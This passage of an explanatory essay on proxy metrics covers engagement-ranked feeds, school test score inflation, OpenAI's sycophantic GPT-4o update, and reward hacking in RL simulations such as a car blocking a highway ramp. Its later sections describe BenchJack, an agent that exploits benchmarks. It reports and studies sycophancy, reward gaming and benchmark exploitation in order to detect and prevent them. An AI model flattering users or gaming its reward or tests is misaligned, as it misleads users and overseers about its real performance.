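Platforms also add up much smaller choices. A feed that ranks posts by engagement treats each predicted reply, share or long look as a sign that the user wants the post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two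 sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with almost no gain in how much people said they wanted the tweets overall, and with a loss on political ones.

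The chronological feed was an imperfect baseline. An algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so some of its effects were probably present in both feeds. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed can give each reader what they ask for and still be bad for political debate, because the answers come only from readers, not from the people the posts attack. But with only about twenty tweets per person, there may have been few civil posts from opponents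 to choose from.

### Ranking by stated preference in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also find a wide gap between engagement and what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange news feeds, and their feeds differed from the engagement ranking even more than random feeds did. These feeds didn't show less from across the political divide, so the narrowing that Milli and colleagues found may not be inevitable.

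People don't always prefer feeds ranked by their stated preferences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what participants wanted. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. When they instead described their wishes through a structured manual process, they split almost evenly between the resulting feeds and the baseline. If ranking by stated preference does poorly, the reason may therefore be how researchers asked for the preferences.

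People's behaviour can also move closer to their stated wishes. In a field study of *Compass* (2026), a system that adjusts feeds to users' stated preferences, people saw more of the content they had asked for and spent a larger share of their watch time on it. This larger share doesn't show whether they watched more or less overall.

Two larger experiments changed feeds without asking users what they wanted. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. An engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the 2024 US election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. After the election, its users said they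 enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported more negative experiences. Platforms could probably make such changes without losing much use, but this study gives little reason to expect happier users.

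Both experiments have the same limitation as the deactivation studies. They changed feeds for a small number of people, so everyone else kept writing posts for the old algorithms. If a platform changed every feed, angry posts might reach fewer readers and people might write fewer of them.

### The case for counting users' choices

Users know things about their lives that researchers don't. Someone may feel slightly worse after an hour on Facebook and still be right to stay, because a group there helps them cope with an illness. An index of happiness and anxiety could miss that benefit, while the amount they would need to be paid to quit Facebook would include it.

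Surveys about what people want can also mislead, because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may describe the taste they would like to have. When someone reads an angry political post to the end and then says they don't want more like it, they may have given in to temptation by reading it, or they may be embarrassed to admit they want more. We can't tell which from Milli and colleagues' data.

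People can end up in a product market trap even if they are perfectly rational and have full self-control, because each of them is making the best choice available. The $55 is a reasonable estimate of what the average student in the TikTok sample would lose by being the only one to leave, which is what matters if a parent bans one child from the app. It is misleading when used to judge the effect of everyone leaving together, an option the student never had.

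A separate objection is that some social media use reflects poor self-control. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that addiction causes about a third of use. Total minutes would then overstate how much people want to use these platforms, though most use would have other causes. Deliberate choices, such as following an account or turning down $50 to leave, are better evidence of what people want than lingering on a video.

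The best way to find out whether people want a platform to exist may be to offer them a real collective choice. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest working with small groups who deactivate together. Researchers could ask groups of friends how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to leave for a month, and then carry out some of the choices. A few friends leaving together would still miss out on whatever the rest of the campus does online, but they would know the offer was genuine.

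## School test scores: checking gains against a test nobody was rewarded for

Education researchers can check a gain in test scores by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that doesn't affect anybody's pay, job or promotion. When schools are under pressure to raise scores on one test, the second test usually shows a smaller gain. This kind of check is harder for social media, because researchers have no agreed way to measure directly whether it does people good.

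### How scores can rise when pupils know no more

A test covers only a sample of the curriculum. A maths test might have 40 questions, but parents and officials want to know how well pupils have learned all the maths they are supposed to be taught. The score is a fair estimate of that as long as teachers don't favour the topics on the test.

Suppose a year of maths consists of 200 equally important skills, and the test covers 40 of them. A class has time to learn 100. A teacher who ignores the test teaches half of the tested skills and half of the others. A teacher whose job depends on the score teaches all 40 tested skills and 60 of the others.

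| | Ignoring the test | Teaching to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested skills learned, out of 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Other skills learned, out of 160 | 80 | 60 |
| Score on the test | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the whole subject learned | 50% | 50% |

The score doubles although pupils know as much maths as before and nobody has cheated. A new test drawn at random from all 200 skills would reveal this, because pupils would still score about 50%. A test of only the 160 other skills would understate pupils' overall knowledge, because their score on it would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

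Teachers can do this only if they can predict the questions, which is often easy. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Texas released its questions every year and that the next year's test looked much the same. Teachers can also move time between subjects. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) cites survey evidence that elementary teachers in Kentucky divided their time between maths and science according to which one the state tested in their grade.

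### Measuring score inflation

Education researchers call the excess gain score inflation:

score inflation = gain on the rewarded test − gain on the second test

Tests use different scales, so researchers first divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Suppose the average on the rewarded test rises from 50 to 58, with a standard deviation of 20. The average on the second test rises from 240 to 243, with a standard deviation of 30. The gains are 0.40 and 0.10 standard deviations, so score inflation, the difference between them, is 0.30, and three-quarters of the gain on the rewarded test did not carry over to the second. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first gain would move the median pupil to about the 66th percentile of the old distribution, and the second only to the 54th.

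Klein and colleagues don't compare the pass rates that states usually report, because the same improvement can change a pass rate by a lot or a little, depending on how many pupils were close to the pass mark. With normally distributed scores, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations raises a pass rate of 50% to 62%, but a pass rate of 90% only to 94%. Two tests with different pass marks could therefore show different gains even if pupils had improved equally on both.

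### Giving pupils their district's old test

A large, poor urban school district in the United States replaced its standardised tests after 1986. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 of the district's schools in 1990. Scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which is the national average for pupils tested in spring.

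| Year | Maths test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

Maths scores fell by about half a year when the district changed tests, then recovered. Over the same period, scores on the old test fell by four months. That fall doesn't necessarily mean pupils knew less maths in 1990 than in 1986, because preparation had probably raised the 1986 score too.

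The old test compared pupils with an older national sample. On newer norms, the 1990 score on the old test drops to 3.7, the same as the score on the new test in 1987. Schools therefore did about equally well in 1987 and 1990 on tests that teachers weren't used to preparing pupils for. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that most of the recovery on the new test was not real improvement.

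Koretz and colleagues also compared the scores of pupils who took both tests in 1990. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 48th percentile on the new test and the 35th on the old one. The reading results were mixed. Scores on the old reading test had also fallen by about four months since 1986. But pupils did almost as well on it as on the new test, where scores had never recovered from the change of tests.

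Pupils may not try as hard on a researcher's test. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions but the same design, a few weeks after the official one. The results were within one month or two percentile points of the official scores, so low effort is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. They concede that practice on the official test could have hidden some loss of effort.

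*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that Koretz and colleagues didn't name the district or the tests. This is a real weakness because outsiders can't check the data or repeat the study in the same place. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, and another district withdrew weeks before the testing. Later studies used named places and official data.

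### Texas: gains several times larger on the state's own test

Texas fully introduced its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and officials judged teachers and principals partly by the results. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared the state test scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state, with no consequences for them or their teachers. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The difference between the two gains, which measures score inflation, was about 0.18 for white pupils and as much as 0.34 for the group that gained most on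 the state test. Even the NAEP gain was not unusual, because reading scores rose across the country in those years.

The gap between white and black pupils also shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, where it reached a full standard deviation by 1998, about twice the gap on the state test. Some pupils got nearly every question right on the state test and had little room to improve, which may explain part of the narrowing. But this limit would also have held down the average gain on the state test, so it can't explain why that gain was larger than the gain on NAEP.

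Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools other tests a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these other tests usually did well on the rest, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). But the correlation between schools' average scores on the state maths test and on the other maths test was 0.02. With only 20 schools, the true figure could be as high as about 0.46, and the schools were not a representative sample. Even so, the state test seems to have been a poor guide to which of these schools taught maths best.

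### Chicago: a jump on one test but not the other

In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms on a reading test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The city could dismiss or reassign staff at schools that didn't improve. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach minimum scores in reading and maths to move up a year.

Jacob compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy and estimated that the policy raised Iowa test scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's pupils also took a state test. Their scores on it were rising before 1996 and kept rising afterwards, but with no comparable jump. After adjusting for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect on state test scores.

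Subtracting one of Jacob's estimates from the other would not give score inflation, because they are on different scales. He divided the Iowa test estimate by the standard deviation of pupils' scores, and the state test estimate by the standard deviation of schools' averages, which is much smaller. In Klein's 20 Texas schools, for example, the standard deviation in maths was 13.6 points for pupils' scores and 3.8 for schools' averages. A gain of 1.4 points there would be 0.10 pupil-level standard deviations but 0.37 school-level ones.

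### What makes the second test a fair check

In a simulation, researchers can write down the true reward exactly, but nobody has a perfect measure of what a child knows about maths. A second test is a good held-out measure if it covers the content people care about, nobody gains from higher scores on it, the pupils who take it and their effort are comparable over time, and it is precise enough to detect a plausible amount of score inflation.

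Chicago's state test was an imperfect check because schools had some stake in its results. It had been the test that mattered before 1995, because newspapers used its results to compare schools, and in 1995 the state began using it to put weak schools on a watch list. Once the city attached heavier consequences to the Iowa test, schools may have shifted their preparation from the state test to the Iowa test. That would have lowered state scores and hidden some real learning.

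Kentucky's state test produced large early gains. In a single year, the average index rose from 26.4 to 33.2 for fourth graders and from 27.9 to 38.4 for twelfth graders (Education Week, 1994). But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how far the gains reflected real learning. Jacob lists Koretz and Barron's work among studies suggesting that gains from test preparation may not carry over to other exams.

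The average NAEP reading score of Kentucky's fourth graders then rose as well, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points. But schools also excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English, raising the excluded share from 3.9% to 8.9%. Including the additional 5% would have made the gain statistically insignificant if they had scored about 34 points below the pupils who took the test, and would have eliminated it if they had scored about 113 points below.

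Lauress Wise reviewed the result, using the excluded pupils' scores on the state test to estimate how they would have done on NAEP, and upheld the gain. Richard Innes, an airline pilot who had first questioned the gain, told Education Week (1999) that Wise was comparing "apples to oranges". Excluding pupils can affect results on the rewarded test too. In Chicago, where a special education placement could keep a pupil's score out of the results, the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%.

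Pupils may not try very hard on NAEP, but the gain is still accurate if they tried equally little in both years. On a rewarded test, effort can rise when the consequences begin. After allowing for difficulty, Jacob found that the share of correct answers on Chicago's reading test rose by 3.6 percentage points in the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Pupils seem to have kept concentrating for longer. That part of the gain arose because earlier scores had understated what pupils knew, not because of new knowledge or narrow teaching.

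### Inflation since 2009, and the limits of a small sample

A newer study, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers far more states. It matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores from 2009 to 2024 with NAEP changes for the same state, subject and grade, leaving out the change from 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years, and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the average state gain did not appear on NAEP. From 2015, state scores rose by 0.041 while NAEP scores fell by 0.008.

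The excess of about 0.05 is roughly half of what studies of earlier years found. The paper treats it as a difference between tests and doesn't claim that all of it is inflation.

NAEP is too imprecise to detect an excess of this size in a single state over two years. It tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade, and the typical error in a two-year change is about 0.044 standard deviations, as large as the average excess. A state with the average excess could easily appear to have none, or twice as much. Researchers need to combine many states, look for much larger differences, or wait longer.

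Another option is to use the rewarded test to predict the NAEP change. With the estimates for 2015 onwards, the formula is roughly

predicted NAEP change = −0.008 + 0.22 × (state test change − 0.041)

If a state's own test rises by 0.141, the predicted NAEP change is 0.014. The typical error of this prediction is 0.025, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own figure. Much of this improvement comes from how little the true changes differ between states, since simply predicting the average change for every state would give a typical error of about 0.032. The formula assumes that state tests will continue to be inflated in the same way, so it could fail if a state introduced a new bonus for high scores.

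### Whether the two tests measure the same thing

A gain on the state test that doesn't carry over to NAEP might still be real. If a state wants its pupils to be good at arithmetic and NAEP gives more weight to problem-solving, better arithmetic lessons would raise the state score more than the NAEP score. Klein and colleagues accept that the Texas results don't prove NAEP right and the state test wrong, but they argue that reading and maths can hardly be so different in Texas from the rest of the country.

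Researchers can learn more by looking at individual questions. Jacob compared Chicago pupils who took the same version of the Iowa maths test before and after the policy began. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills. Computation with fractions improved by 5.7 points, while pupils made little or no progress on multi-step word problems or interpreting charts. The largest gains were mostly on skills that are easy to drill and make up much of the test.

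Whether this is inflation depends on what people conclude from the score. Chicago's pupils did get better at fractions, so the score won't badly mislead a parent who takes it as a measure of computation, but it will badly mislead one who thinks it shows that children can use maths to solve unfamiliar problems.

Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) explore a more formal version of this check in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when pupils in two groups have the same overall proficiency but different chances of answering it correctly. If a state's pupils improve on some questions much more than their overall progress would predict, teachers may have been preparing them for those questions. Koretz and McCaffrey tried the method on NAEP's eighth-grade maths questions from 1990 to 2000, comparing five states with large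 gains and five with small gains against the other participating states.

Test designers can also include unpredictable questions in the rewarded test, an approach associated with the "self-monitoring assessments" of Koretz and Béguin (2010). Suppose 34 of 40 questions follow the usual pattern and six test the same skills in an unfamiliar way. If pupils' scores rise from 50% to 70% on the usual questions but only from 50% to 55% on the unfamiliar ones, most of the gain depends on the usual pattern. The same pupils answer both sets on the same day, so differences in effort or in who took the test can't explain the gap.

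Six questions are too few to judge one child, but they could be enough for a district. The designers would need new ones each year, because teachers would soon prepare pupils for the old ones. They would also need to know how hard the planted questions are for pupils who haven't prepared for either kind. Koretz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their 1991 study. They wrote an alternative test with some open-ended questions and used pupils in two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. After the adjustment, pupils in the main district still scored 15 percentile points lower in maths on the alternative test than on the official one.

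### Signs of real learning

Pressure to raise scores can produce some real learning as well as inflated scores. In Texas, fourth graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than scores nationwide. This is the best evidence of a real improvement in Texas, although the state test was fully in place for only the second half of that period. Texas was also excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding more pupils back a year, which may have raised its NAEP average.

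Despite the improvement, pupils in Texas progressed after fourth grade at about the same rate as pupils nationally. White eighth graders in Texas in 1996 scored 56 points higher in maths than white fourth graders there had four years earlier, compared with 54 points nationally. The difference for black pupils was 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and for Hispanic pupils it was 47 points in Texas and 49 nationally.

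In Chicago, scores on the state test continued to rise, and pupils improved somewhat on the more complex questions of the Iowa test. Their scores in science and social studies, which didn't count towards the policy, also rose, though only a quarter to a half as much as in maths and reading. So there is little sign that pupils lost other skills as they gained the tested ones, as those in the invented class did.

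### A ChatGPT update that users liked

An AI company can have the same problem if it trains a model on users' approval and then uses approval to test it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for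 sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's user trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in the training reward. The trials were therefore not an independent check, since a more flattering model could do better on both. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and to block a release over testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

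## Simulated traffic: an optimiser that raised average speed by blocking a ramp

OpenAI saw the full effect of its new reward only after releasing the update to the public. Researchers can find such problems earlier in a simulator, where they can let a program maximise a flawed metric as far as it can while they track the outcome they want.

A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error to collect reward, so changing the reward can completely change its behaviour. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether it optimises for arrival time or fuel use.

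### The merging task

In the merging task, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The learning program controls the acceleration of the others. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind.

The proxy reward is mainly average speed, and the true reward is mainly a short commute. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights for one version of the task. Both rewards include acceleration and the distance between cars, with the same weights, so the only difference is that the proxy uses speed and the true reward uses commute time. Speed seems a reasonable substitute because faster traffic means shorter journeys when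 people drive normally.

The program raised average speed another way, by stopping a controlled car on the ramp and leaving it there. The cars behind it never arrived, but the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down to let anyone in.

In an invented example, 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with 2 km to travel. New cars replace those that finish, so average speed stays the same.

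| | Controlled car merges | Controlled car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the highway, km/h | 60 | 80 |
| Speed on the ramp, km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Average speed, km/h (proxy) | 58 | 72 |
| Average journey after 5 minutes, seconds | 126 | 111 |
| Average journey after 10 minutes, seconds | 126 | 141 |
| Average journey after an hour, seconds | 126 | 441 |

The journey times are for the first 20 cars. When the controlled car stops, the two ramp cars never finish, so the table counts the time they have waited so far. After five minutes, blocking the ramp looks better on both measures. At seven and a half minutes, the two policies have the same average journey time, and after that the average with the ramp blocked keeps rising. An analyst who counted only completed journeys would get an average of 90 seconds and conclude that blocking the ramp had cut commutes by more than a quarter.

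Reporting average speed separately for the highway and the ramp would reveal the problem. Dividing by the number of cars wouldn't help, because average speed is already a per-car rate.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) created this test and eight others in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Each test uses a proxy reward with one of three kinds of flaw. The tests run in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

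- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights. A traffic reward might give too little weight to hard acceleration, which increases carbon emissions.
- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time.
- Scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

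Pan and colleagues trained programs on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward, which they had not used in training. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
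| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
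| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the program switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the merging task, small networks let the controlled car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car and blocked the ramp. The small networks' results showed no trend that would have predicted this.

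These results show that larger networks can do more damage with a flawed proxy, but five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail, because the researchers put the flaws in deliberately.

Longer training, like a larger network, can make an optimiser stronger. The Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained a program on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

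Somebody also has to decide which reward is the true one. In the insulin test, Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so the true reward was low cost and the proxy was low health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even allowing for emergency visits. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, and found reward hacking too. Both experiments show that health and cost can conflict, but not which should matter more.

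### Trying to spot bad policies without the true reward

An operator may rarely see the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad policies without it. They gave a detector an acceptable, trusted policy and measured how differently an unknown policy would act in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random bad policy as less like the trusted policy than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

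Three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on the merging task with speed as the proxy. When the proxy was speed near the merge, the one that had scored 71% dropped to 57%, while the other two scored 75%. These figures are rough, since the first test had only 7 bad policies and 16 acceptable ones. Still, no detector was reliable on every task. This may be partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

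### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Average speed would have passed a simple check on ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed and commute time were clearly correlated under a base policy that imitates human drivers. Optimising for speed created situations that human drivers almost never cause, such as a car stopped indefinitely on a ramp, and the correlation broke down in those situations.

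Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on the merging task. But they compared whole runs by programs early in training and after it, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whose behaviour it describes.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how much harm a correlated proxy can do. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. For a new policy,

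true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far behaviour has moved:

χ² = Σ (new share − base share)² / base share

The sum covers every combination of situation and action. Each combination's share is the fraction of time a policy spends in it, with later moments counting slightly less.

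The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part unrelated to it under the base policy. A program can raise its proxy score by seeking out situations where the leftover part is high. For a given χ², it can gain at most the square root this way, so any further proxy gain must come with a gain in true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and human-like drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. If a new policy stops there 2% of the time and otherwise drives the same way, χ² is about 0.01, and a proxy gain of 0.06 standard deviations is enough to guarantee that the true reward hasn't fallen. If it stops there half the time, χ² is about 24 and the proxy must rise by almost 3 standard deviations. If human-like drivers never stop there, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

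The formula guarantees less for weaker proxies, even though it divides by r. The largest true gain it can guarantee is √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. That multiplier is 0.5 when r is 0.8 and only 0.1 when r is 0.2.

### Keeping the optimiser close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula to design a training method that subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward as a policy moves away from the base policy. They tested it in traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, and in two other environments. In one, a small model's rating of a chatbot's answers was the proxy reward, and a larger model's rating was the true reward. The other was a simple game about watering tomatoes, in which standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered.

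The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 is better than −2.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
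| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while optimising it with the penalty did better. The penalty closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in traffic, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

A real operator might get worse results. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw's team chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which an operator usually can't see. They also found that some policies trained with this method still visited situations the base policy never reached, because the network estimating the difference in behaviour had too little training.

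In the chatbot test, even the true reward, a larger model's ratings, was imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on those ratings because they found that the chatbot could exploit them too with enough optimisation.

### A procedure for adversarial search

The same approach can test a metric before anyone attaches rewards to it.

1. Choose a reference policy, such as current practice, and check that the metric and a held-out outcome move together under it.
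2. Train an optimiser on the metric alone, at several strengths. Vary the size of the network, the length of training and how finely it can control its actions.
3. Plot the metric and the held-out outcome against the strength of the optimiser, and look for a point where the metric keeps rising but the outcome stops improving or falls.
4. Have people watch the highest-scoring policies alongside the reference policy, even if the plot looks fine.
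5. Fix the metric and search again.

The held-out outcome has to meet the same conditions as the second test in the school studies. In the merging task, it must also cover a long enough period to count the cars that are still waiting.

Watching the policies can reveal what kind of fix is needed. In Riverraid, some policies trained to survive without shooting found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, so they earned a high proxy reward by doing nothing. Someone watching would see that the simulator needed fixing, which wouldn't be obvious from the scores.

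Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated much of the last two steps. In their method, an evaluator compares pairs of runs, one from a program trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy, and picks the better run in each pair. The method then adds a correction to the proxy, trains a new program and repeats the comparison. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, they designed the correction to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one, because many exploits come from rewarding some action too highly.

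The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference in all four test environments, including the merging task. But the evaluator was a simulation based on the true reward, with some random errors. Real people might miss an exploit that takes ten minutes to show its harm. In the insulin test, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. A metric that passes after a repair therefore needs another search with a stronger optimiser.

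An analyst can also keep the policy fixed and search over possible goals. Liu and colleagues calculate the true reward under which the policy would perform worst, among those with the assumed correlation to the proxy. That reward's weights show which features, such as acceleration or the distance between cars, the policy is most likely to have sacrificed.

### Measuring the damage from gaming

Once a search finds an exploit, how much harm it does matters more than its existence. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data.

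Price of Gaming = (welfare with honest behaviour − welfare with gaming) / welfare with honest behaviour

In the repair scheme, honest work produced a benefit of 800 hours and the year with 300 faults produced 400 hours, so the Price of Gaming was 0.5.

The second measure, the Manipulability Index, is the largest value of this ratio over all the ways one participant could change their behaviour:

increase in metric / (increase in welfare + ε)

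Any decrease counts as zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These choices make the index hard to interpret. The extra faults raised the metric by 1,600 hours and lowered the benefit, so the ratio is 1,600 if ε is 1 and 16,000 if ε is 0.1. The ratio would be the same if the benefit hadn't changed. An index of zero rules out gaming, but only because it rules out every change that would raise the metric, including genuine improvements.

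The Price of Gaming is easier to use. In a simple simulation, Kim and colleagues let 30% of participants game the metric, and welfare fell from 0.952 to 0.325, a Price of Gaming of 0.66. The metric also fell, from 0.952 to 0.358, so anyone with earlier results would have seen that something was wrong, although Kim and colleagues argue that the loss in welfare would be difficult to notice from the metric alone.

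The experiment with real training is a better example of a misleading metric. Thirty participants trained a model to recognise ten types of clothing, and the public metric covered only five of them. When 30% of participants ignored the other five types, the public metric rose from 0.868 to 0.972, while accuracy on the neglected types fell from 0.898 to 0.862. The Price of Gaming was 0.04, counting only accuracy on the neglected types as welfare. Accuracy across all ten types rose from 0.877 to 0.888, so the price would be slightly negative if welfare included all ten.

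Kim and colleagues also found that a smaller gap between metric and welfare doesn't necessarily mean less harm. When they cut the weight of the public part of the metric from 100% to 20% in the simple simulation, the gap narrowed from 0.058 to 0.011, but the Price of Gaming rose from 0.642 to 0.675 because welfare also fell.

Estimates of either measure depend on which gaming strategies the researchers try. A strategy that nobody tested might do more damage.

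### Language models that look for exploits

Language models can try far more strategies than a human reviewer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an agent that audits AI benchmarks by trying to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. A system that does none of the work should score badly, so a high score is evidence of a flaw, even without a separate measure of the true goal. BenchJack also produces a working exploit that the benchmark's designers can run.

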